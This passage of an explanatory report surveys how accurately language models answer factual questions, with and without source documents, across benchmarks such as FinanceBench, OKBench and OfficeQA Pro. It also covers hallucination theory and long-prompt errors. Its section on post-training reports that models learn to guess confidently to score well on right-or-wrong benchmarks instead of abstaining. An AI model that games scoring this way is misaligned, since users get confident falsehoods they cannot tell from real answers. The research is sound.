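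The agent's accuracy rose by 46% in relative terms, while its errors fell by about 26%, from 63.9% to 47.4% of the questions. Tang and colleagues and OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) both mistakenly describe the improvement as a 46% reduction in errors. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.5 as the first model to pass 50% on the benchmark. That seems true only for agents working from the original PDFs, since two agents tested in March had already passed 50% with parsed text. A Databricks researcher quoted by OpenAI saw the largest gains in reading digits from old scans, which fits the earlier evidence that legibility was a large part of the problem.

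In mid-2026, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* presented 90 new questions on about 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Answering a question takes 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two in the first version. Four leading models averaged 37.5% in agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 52.8% in Databricks' own agent, Genie, which works from parsed text. Genie differs in other ways, so parsing may not account for the whole gain. In a separate comparison, five models averaged 26.0% in the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. The best system, from a student competition, reached 63.3%.

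For the second version, Databricks removed questions that a model could answer from memory or from the web, and it reports no scores for models given the exact pages. The second version therefore adds results on how well models search an archive, but it doesn't compare how they do with less and with more information.

File names and folders can also give an agent more or less information about what an archive contains. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, ran newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 OfficeQA questions and changed only the names and arrangement of the files. Agents needed 3 to 6 search steps per question when the files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and sat in a deep tree of folders. Park and colleagues report accuracy only as ratios between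 set-ups, so their results don't show how many questions the models answered correctly.

### One day's news

News published after a model was trained is a cleaner test of what a document adds than company filings or Treasury bulletins, which may be in its training data. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects the past day's articles and has GPT-4.1 write questions about them. A second step discards questions that are ambiguous or that refer to "the article". On 22 March 2025, this produced 2,350 questions for about four dollars in total.

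Each model answered once with only the question and once with the question and the article it was based on (the oracle condition). The researchers tested both conditions in two formats, a short written answer and a choice among four options. In the model names below, "1B" means one billion parameters.

| Model | Short answer, question only | Short answer, with article | Four options, question only | Four options, with article |
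|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.6% | 70.1% | 31.1% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.0% | 85.5% | 41.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.2% | 89.8% | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 91.8% | 60.0% | 96.6% |

For these recent facts, having the source article mattered far more than model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a phone, answered 85.5% of the short-answer questions correctly with the article, while the much larger GPT-4o answered 17.7% correctly without it.

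The answer options also give a model information. If Gemma-3-27B could answer 17% of the questions from memory and picked at random among four options on the rest, it would score about 38%. It scored 54%, so the options evidently helped it identify a likely answer or rule out unlikely ones. A multiple-choice test without documents therefore makes a model's memory look better than it would in ordinary use, where questions come without options.

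When the article was provided, adding answer options lowered the smallest models' scores. Gemma-3-1B scored 70% with short answers and 59% with options, and the two other models with a billion parameters or fewer also did worse with options. Li and colleagues attribute the low multiple-choice scores to weak reading comprehension, but the short-answer results suggest that the models also had trouble choosing among the options.

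Some of the questions asked about old facts, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born. In a check of 200 questions from a later day, annotators judged 92% to be clear, but only 66% to be both clear and new. Old facts may therefore account for some of the 17% that Gemma-3-27B got right without the article. The score with the article may be slightly low because the grader would have rejected a correct answer that differed from the answer key in more than capitals or punctuation.

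Li and colleagues also replaced the article with the top three search results from that day's news. With four answer options, Gemma-3-27B scored 95.3% when the search used BM25, a standard method that matches words, and 77.2% when it used DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning. The researchers suggest that names and specific phrases in news favour word matching.

BM25 placed the original article among the top three results for only 69% of questions. If Gemma-3-27B had merely matched its question-only accuracy on the other 31%, it would have scored about 83% overall. It scored 12 points higher than that, probably because other retrieved articles reported the same facts.

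### How the three sets of questions differ

The next table takes one model from each benchmark. The OKBench scores are for short answers.

| | FinanceBench | OfficeQA Pro | OKBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-3-27B |
| Questions | 150 | 133 | 2,350 |
| Typical task | Find and combine figures, or assess a company | Read old tables and calculate | Find a name, number or short phrase |
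| Question only | 9% | under 1% | 17% |
| Exact source | 85% | 57% as PDFs, 65% as parsed text | 90% |

In each case, providing the exact source raises accuracy by more than 55 points. The size of the gain depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. Islam and colleagues wanted clear-cut questions that any usable system should answer, and kept some that need only general knowledge. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues removed questions that models already knew the answers to, then those that agents could already solve, which lowers accuracy both with and without the source. Li and colleagues asked for facts that had only just appeared, which lowers accuracy without the source but doesn't make the source harder to read.

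When models are given the source, their error rates still seem to rise with the amount of work a question requires. When the task is to copy a phrase from an article, about 10% of answers are marked wrong, some because of differences in wording. On the Treasury questions, most of which need more than basic arithmetic, GPT-5.4 gets 35% wrong or leaves them unanswered even with parsed text. The models and grading rules also differ, so the percentages alone can't prove that the extra work causes the errors. The rounding and formula errors that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found are better evidence, because more text from the bulletins would not have prevented them.

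All three benchmarks mostly test the effect of missing facts. OfficeQA Pro's reviewers reworded any question that allowed two equally good answers, and OKBench's software discarded ambiguous questions. FinanceBench kept a few ambiguous questions, such as whether a company is "capital-intensive", and its graders accepted any defensible answer. People at work often ask questions that nobody has checked for ambiguity, so giving the model the exact source may help them less than these scores suggest.

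The benchmarks differ most in how the number of wrong answers changed. On FinanceBench, GPT-4-Turbo's wrong answers rose from 5 to 22 when it was given the exact pages, because it had mostly abstained without them. On OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 mostly guessed without the PDFs, and its wrong answers fell from more than 80% of the questions to at most 43% with them. OKBench does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. A company would have to find out how often its model answers without documents before expecting them to reduce the number of false statements.

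## Answering from memory alone

A model that has no document to read answers a factual question the way it continues any other text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Because the question asks for a day and a month, most of the probability for the first token goes to numbers from 01 to 31. If the question were about Albert Einstein, "14" would get nearly all of it, because the training text repeatedly links Einstein with 14 March. Few documents mention Kalai's birthday, so the probability spreads over many days. The software still picks one, and the model then generates a month that fits. The finished date looks the same whether its first token had a probability of 99% or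 4%. The model answers "I don't know" only if training has made that response likely after this kind of question.

An invented answer can contain correct parts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but got the year wrong by one, so a reader who checked only the university might have trusted the title.

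Models therefore recall facts well when many documents repeat them, but poorly when the facts are rare, private or newer than the training data. Company data is often all three. Last quarter's sales by region may exist only in an internal database, and an expenses policy only on the company's network. Even a published figure may appear only in one filing and a few copies, surrounded by similar figures for other years. These limits are consistent with the very low closed-book scores on company filings and Treasury bulletins.

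### Why fitting the training text produces errors

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and answer questions helpfully. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining causes models to give false answers and that post-training fails to correct this.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would fit its training text very badly, and pretraining rewards a good fit. To show that a well-fitted model must make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing answers with an easier task, which is to sort answers into valid and invalid ones. The test for this task is half valid answers drawn from the training text and half wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take it. The model accepts an answer if it gives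 that answer a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. For a birthday, *E* is 364. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid answers. For a birthday *V* is 2, because "I don't know" is valid as well as the right date. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

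The proof uses the two mistakes a sorter can make, which are accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If the model accepts a tenth of the *E* wrong answers, each of those has a probability above 1/*E*, so the model will write one of them more than a tenth of the time. The model rejects right answers when it gives them too little probability. If it is well calibrated, the missing probability must be on other answers that it also rejects, and nearly all of those are wrong. The misclassification rate is the average of the rates of these two mistakes, because half the test is valid and half is invalid. The 2 appears because the sum of the two rates is twice their average.

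Suppose the question is about the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, and the text always answers such questions with a date. The model can't distinguish the person's correct birthday from incorrect ones better than chance, so its misclassification rate is one half. Its error rate is then at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% for a well-calibrated model.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

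To estimate how many questions will be about such people, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Sixty are about a few celebrities, 20 are about ten people mentioned twice each, and 20 are about people mentioned only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, so a model trained on the other 99 would know nothing about them. About 20% of new questions from the same source should therefore be about people the model has never seen. If it always gives a birthday, as the training text does, it will get nearly all of these questions wrong.

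This is the reasoning behind the much-quoted rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. The errors it predicts are mainly about people who don't appear at all, and a model may well have memorised a birthday it saw once. The 20% is a share of statements. In the example, 20 of the 100 statements are about people who appear only once, but those 20 people are most of the people mentioned.

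The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With *N* training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million examples, 20 million of them one-off facts, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, before subtracting δ. With one million examples, the third term grows to almost 12% and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. With 100 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing, so the small example above only illustrates the idea. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to the bound, so the bound can't be raised by much.

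### How far the argument reaches

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that there is only one way to state each fact. Real text meets neither assumption, which should only increase the model's errors. The theorem also assumes that people's questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Employees ask about their own company far more often than the web mentions it, so their questions probably involve a higher share of unseen facts.

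The theorem assumes that the facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, where one person's gives no clue to another's. This assumption is more doubtful for business use, because a company's costs this year are usually close to last year's. That may be why many of the wrong answers given from memory in the Treasury test were close to the right figure. The theorem is too pessimistic for someone who needs only a rough figure, though the last digits are nearly as arbitrary as a birthday.

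The theorem's most important condition is calibration. The bound is weak when the calibration error δ is large, and post-training can make δ large. In OpenAI's measurements, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for the finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues disagree with several writers who have called hallucination inevitable, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

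The obvious objection is that such a program answers very few questions. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. So the two sides may disagree less than it seems. A model can avoid errors if it is allowed to abstain, and the dispute is about how much less useful abstaining makes it.

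### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think it often teaches guessing instead, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. A model that guesses 365 birthdays it hasn't learned gets one right and 364 wrong on average, yet these benchmarks score it above a model that abstains every time. The confidence-threshold rule described earlier would remove the incentive to guess.

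"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that adding a separate hallucination test does little to offset this as long as the main leaderboards reward guesses.

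This part of the argument describes the incentives plausibly, but the 2025 paper doesn't compare two copies of a model trained under different scoring rules, so it can't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. Users and raters might also encourage guessing if they prefer a confident reply to a refusal.

### What current models know and how often they guess

Benchmark scoring has started to change. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, scores recall and guessing separately. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers all 3,000 questions once, in its own words and without tools. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the company's overall ranking of models and avoidance of hallucination for 5%, so a mainstream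 ranking now gives some credit for abstaining.

The test defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining when it fails to give a right one, which is very different from the share of its answers that are wrong. In the earlier comparison of two invented systems, System A never abstained, so its hallucination rate is 100%. System B gave 5 wrong answers and abstained on 40 questions, so its rate is 5/45, or 11%.

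The rate can go up when a model improves. If System B correctly answered ten of the questions it had skipped, it would still have five wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 5/35, or 14%. The rate is best read alongside accuracy and the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and runs from −100 to 100.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, at its maximum effort setting. The 12-point difference means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. The next table also includes two earlier versions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compared in September. The table's figures for wrong answers and for partial or missing answers are calculated from the published rates and scores.

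| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | original | original | v1.1 |
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% | 79% |
| Wrong | 22.0% | 23.8% | about 12% |
| Partial or not attempted | 12.6% | 9.0% | about 9% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but their net scores were level. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and its shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points. The new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so Fable 5.2's improvement is probably larger than the table shows. Still, when the best model in the test doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

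Other models guess much less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's best model. The questions have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop. The drop is good evidence that later training can change how often a model guesses, although it doesn't show what Google did.

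LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It can't store many facts, so its rank illustrates that recalling facts and not answering when they are missing are separate abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that accuracy on the test rises strongly with size among open-weight models. A company that picks the model with the lowest hallucination rate may get one that seldom answers.

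The questions also have definite answers in authoritative sources. Recall cannot supply figures that exist only inside a company, so only the habit of abstaining carries over to questions about them.

### Asking about things that don't exist

When a question is about something invented, any definite answer is wrong, so a researcher can count errors without an answer key. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 fake terms and names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from "enteric", "macromolecule" and "nuclear chemistry") and "Battle for Wagner" (from the names of historical events). They discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

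Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, answered the full set of questions. When asked what a nonexistent term or name meant, the models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time on average. They wrongly said yes 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it existed. Both rates varied widely between models. Across all question types, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

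Jung and Gonen also tested larger and newer models on a sample of about 1,000 terms. The table shows how often some of them answered as if the term were real.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
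| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

When asked whether the terms existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model, answered no for nearly all of them, but it defined more than 40% of them when the question presupposed that they existed. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so its errors evidently depend on the wording of the question as well as on missing facts. In ordinary text, a definition usually follows "What does X mean?", so a definition is a likely continuation even when X is unfamiliar. A manager who asks what a clause in a supplier's contract means, without attaching the contract, also presupposes that the clause exists.

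Some of these "hallucinations" are fairly reasonable. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug interprets it much as a doctor might. Jung and Gonen count that as an error unless the reply signals that it is a guess. Dates can't be worked out from the parts of a term, and most models in the table invented far fewer dates.

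Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare real concepts (at most 15 mentions in the document collection), across 64 combinations of model, question and data. The correlation with common concepts was 0.31. This supports using invented terms to study how models handle obscure ones, such as a small supplier or a niche product. But the comparison covers how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong, since an answer about a rare real concept may be correct.

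The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones. Abstaining replies could also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them and found false statements in 11. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, one model replied that the event wasn't widely known, then described a collision with a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

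### Judging business research without the evidence

Business users often ask for a judgement rather than a fact, such as whether a marketing tactic works. In *Unstable Intelligence*, a study in the *Rutgers Business Review*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, without giving it the article's data or results, and compared its answers with the article's findings. They asked each question ten times in identical words.

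| | GPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all hypotheses | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct, hypotheses the study had not supported | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The 80% is much less impressive than it looks, because answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so even if it was right on every supported one, at least 76% of the 719 hypotheses must have been supported for its overall accuracy to reach 80%.

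Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance and arrive at 60%, but they assume that a guesser would be right half the time. If 80% of the hypotheses were supported, Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, would be about 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They describe ChatGPT as predisposed to confirm what it reads, but it may equally have learned that most hypotheses in published articles are supported. Answering on that basis would usually be right but would not help identify the unsupported hypotheses.

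The study doesn't measure hallucination in the same sense as the other two. Cicek and colleagues note that a hypothesis one study failed to support may still be true, and the model had to answer true or false, with no option to abstain. The models are also old now, and GPT-5 mini was small even in 2025. A stronger model might recall more of the articles, which are all free to read online, but it couldn't recall a company's unpublished experiment.

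The answers varied because the software usually picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. In 2025, GPT-5 mini changed its answer at least once in ten tries on about 95 of the 719 hypotheses. It gave the same answer all ten times on the other 624, but was wrong on about one in six of them, or roughly 100. Those hypotheses account for roughly 70% of all its wrong answers. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat a question and compare the answers, which would expose the inconsistent answers but not these repeated errors.

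## Errors when the prompt contains everything needed

Even with the exact pages in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo got 15% of the FinanceBench questions wrong. A model that has the right page still has to find the relevant passage, read it correctly, combine it with others, calculate, and state no more than the text supports. Small error rates add up over these steps. If a model gets each of the five steps right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 86% of the time.

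Suppose a user supplies a retailer's annual report, which contains the following lines, and asks for the 2025 gross margin and its change from 2024.

| USD thousands | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,200 | 41,900 |
| Cost of sales | 31,330 | 26,816 |

Gross margin is revenue minus cost of sales, as a share of revenue. It was 35.0% in 2025, down from 36.0%. The model can make a mistake at any step in working this out, and each mistake produces a plausible answer.

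| Step | Error | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | Uses a similar table that covers only the online shop | The margin of one part of the business |
| Read it | Uses the 2024 column | A margin of 36.0% for 2025 |
| Read it | Takes thousands for millions | Revenue of $48.2 billion instead of $48.2 million |
| Combine figures | Subtracts 2024 costs from 2025 revenue | A margin of 44.4% |
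| Calculate | Divides the profit by costs instead of revenue | A margin of 53.8% |
| State only what the text supports | Adds that higher wages caused the fall | A cause that isn't in the report |

The unit error leaves the margin unchanged because both figures are wrong by the same factor, so a correct margin isn't evidence that the model read the units correctly. Higher wages may have caused the fall, but the user can't tell from this report.

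Islam and colleagues saw a similar range of errors across all their set-ups. Calculation errors ranged from slight to several orders of magnitude. Models also reported growth in the wrong direction and made up legal information. Many wrong answers came with long, well-organised calculations, which made them harder to catch.

### Which steps go wrong

Strong models rarely fail to find a single fact in a fairly short prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on business-style documents that software had generated from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best models correctly answered about 98% of questions about a single document and about 96% of questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents.

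Weaker models had much more trouble combining facts than finding them. Qwen3 14B answered 83% of the single-document questions correctly but only 44% of those that spanned several documents. A company that tests a cheap model on simple lookups could easily overestimate how well it will total a set of invoices.

Language models answer questions about tables less accurately than questions about prose. Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) wrote 93 questions about eight AI research papers for *FATHOMS-RAG*. In one set-up, software converted the papers to text, recovered the structure of their tables, and put the relevant papers in the prompt. The best model scored 0.78 out of 1 on questions about ordinary text, while scores on tables were typically 0.23 or lower. But the software cut long papers at 15,000 characters, so some tables were probably missing, and the gap probably overstates how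 hard tables are to read.

A model also makes more mistakes when it has to report more at once. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts about healthcare software adoption, each with a supporting quote. The model spliced together separate pieces of text in 6% of its quotes when it reported one fact per call, and in 15% when it reported four to seven. Pages with more facts may also be harder to quote from, so the number of facts may not explain the whole increase. The developers catch these errors with ordinary text matching, and a user can do the same by searching the document for the quoted words.

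Long chains of reasoning cause errors even when the model does not have to search for the facts. In one test, Moharir and colleagues replaced their case files with structured data listing the facts and the links between them. On questions whose answer was a chain of evidence, accuracy was 100% for chains of three or four steps and 50% for chains of ten, although it did not fall steadily in between. The errors Databricks found in the Treasury test, such as rounding too early, also occurred after the models had the right pages.

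People find this kind of reasoning hard too. Moharir and colleagues gave three engineering students 60 of these questions, along with packets containing the needed evidence and some distracting entries. The students' majority answer was right on 63% of the questions. Given the same packets, GPT-5.1 got 47% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 42%.

### Longer prompts

Roig's main finding is that accuracy falls as the prompt gets longer. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse at the longer length. The exception was a tiny model that got most questions wrong at both lengths. The median drop across all 26 was 10.4 percentage points. Roig also tested eleven models at 200,000 tokens, and the next table shows four of them.

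| Share of all questions correct | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

No one would have predicted from the results at 128,000 tokens that the two GLM models would collapse at 200,000, a length both officially support. At 128,000, GLM 4.7 had lost only 3 points, less than almost any other model. A company that plans to paste in whole filings should therefore test a model at the length of those filings.

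These scores include questions that the documents don't answer, where the correct reply is that the information is missing. GLM 4.6 made up answers to 72% of those questions at 200,000 tokens, so much of its steep drop came from a failure to abstain. Questions about a single document better show the effect of length when the prompt contains the answer. On those, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 82% at 200,000. On questions that span documents, it fell from 93% to 61%, but those questions also involve more work as length increases because the longer collections contain more documents.

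Accuracy can start to fall at much shorter lengths. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested models on prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always contained the evidence needed to check a claim. Average accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, but two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

Newer models have the same problem. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing freely. All three lost accuracy on a set of long-document tasks once the input passed 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not account for the whole drop.

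*LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models working as agents and varied the amount of material in their environment. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at 8,000 tokens, 96%, but GPT-5.2 was more consistent as the material grew to 256,000 tokens. Agents have to collect much of this material with tools, so part of the decline in scores may come from facts they never retrieved. The ranking still shows that the best model for a short document may not be the best for a long one.

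### Where the fact appears

Roig cites *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of how position affects accuracy, as evidence that models struggle with information in the middle of a long prompt. The models it tested are long out of date, but current models still have this problem.

*General Decision Models* repeated this kind of test with questions that each depend on one sentence hidden in unrelated text. All three models were less accurate when the sentence was near the middle of the prompt than when it was closer to the start or the end. The prompts were 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, much shorter than a 250-page filing.

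In a company's annual report, the financial statements usually come well after the opening pages and before many pages of notes. Moving the relevant statement to the start or end of the prompt adds no information but may still improve the model's answer.

The position of the question matters too, as Islam and colleagues found when they gave models the same documents and questions in both orders.

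| | Question after the document | Question before the document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing | 78% | 25% |
| Claude 2, whole filing | 76% | 37% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, exact pages | 85% | 89% |

(The 78% is the same result as the 79% for whole filings in the earlier FinanceBench table. It is 118 of 150, rounded differently.)

When the prompt contained the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo answered about 80 fewer of the 150 questions correctly with the question at the front than at the end, although the information was the same. When the prompt contained only the exact pages, it answered about six more correctly with the question at the front, a difference that could easily be chance. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the question after reading thousands of tokens. The multiple-choice experiment with small models, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

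GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2 date from 2023, so the gap may be much smaller in current models. Putting the question after a long document is still a sensible default because it takes no extra effort.

### True but irrelevant material

A longer prompt usually contains more irrelevant text. To measure the effect of this text, Moharir and colleagues asked models the same questions with the full case file (50,000 to 100,000 tokens) and with only the entries needed for the answer. They then gave models the same entries as structured data instead of prose. The first two figures in the table are derived from the differences they report.

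| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full case file | about 18% |
| Only the relevant entries, as prose | about 38% |
| Only the relevant entries, as structured data | 59% |

Removing everything except the relevant entries more than doubled accuracy, and a clearer format added about as many points again. Even with only the relevant entries in the clearest format, the models got 41% of the questions wrong, so reasoning errors remain a large part of the problem. The gain from removing text may overstate the harm done by irrelevant text alone, because the full files also contain contradictory accounts, which can mislead a model in other ways.

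*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly by adding irrelevant text to questions that models could already answer from the passage supplied. Accuracy fell markedly on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, but stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, whose questions need only one passage. Roig likewise found that long prompts hurt performance most on questions that span several documents. A model that needs two facts can pick the wrong passage for either one, and a longer prompt contains more wrong passages.

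Once a prompt has sufficient context, adding true but irrelevant text doesn't make it more complete and can make the answer harder to find. The question about the retailer's margin can be answered from four figures with their units and years, so including the other 200 pages of the report only gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Trimming a prompt is difficult because someone must first know which text is relevant. For example, a user who pastes in only a company's income statement could leave out a footnote disclosing that the company has restated last year's revenue. When in doubt, it is safer to keep the relevant statement with its notes and omit the rest of the report than to keep only the lines that seem to answer the question. A missing fact can make a correct answer impossible, which is worse than the reduced chance of a correct answer that comes with extra text.

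### Staying within the document

A model can find and read everything correctly and still add something that isn't in the source. FACTS Grounding, the document test from Cheng and colleagues, checks for this. Each prompt includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request for something such as a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents come from fields such as finance, law and medicine. Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version with 1,719 prompts, and the second version uses the same prompts.

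Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every response. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so one invented cause is enough to fail a long, otherwise accurate summary. The judges also fail responses that avoid the request, such as a summary that says only that the company "faced challenges". The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

In December 2025, the highest score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%.

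The judges make many mistakes, so these scores don't mean that a quarter of the best model's responses contained unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that the human raters found 252 of these responses fully supported and 68 not. The table also includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges in the first version of the test.

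| Judge | Unsupported responses it passed (of 68) | Supported responses it failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 |

The old judge missed most of the unsupported responses. The new judges catch more of them but also fail many responses that people accept. A judge that passed every response would agree with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than either Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%). Cheng and colleagues chose their judges using a measure that weights supported and unsupported responses equally, which makes sense when the aim is to catch errors.

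If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model whose responses were all supported by its document would score only about 78%, four points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, and a model with no supported responses would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, so the error rates evidently do vary. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often they add unsupported claims. Comparisons across versions of the test also need care, because the 2024 judges were more lenient. The top score that year was 83.6%, higher than any of the later scores given here.

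The test also provides little evidence about the other steps. Its writers avoided prompts that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so a model could do well on it and still divide by the wrong figure when calculating a margin.

### Summaries

Summarising is a simpler test of faithfulness, because all the information should come from one article. For its leaderboard, the software company Vectara has models summarise articles from a private collection, and a detector called HHEM estimates whether each summary is consistent with its article. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them.

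Automatic detectors miss errors that people notice. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara employees, presents an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that is given the errors people have already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. These examples make it agree with human judgements considerably more often than earlier automatic methods do, but only on articles that people have annotated. It could still miss an error that no earlier summary had made.

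On the FaithJudge leaderboard in 2025, hallucination rates were 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, so the figures are most useful for showing how much models differ when they have the whole source.

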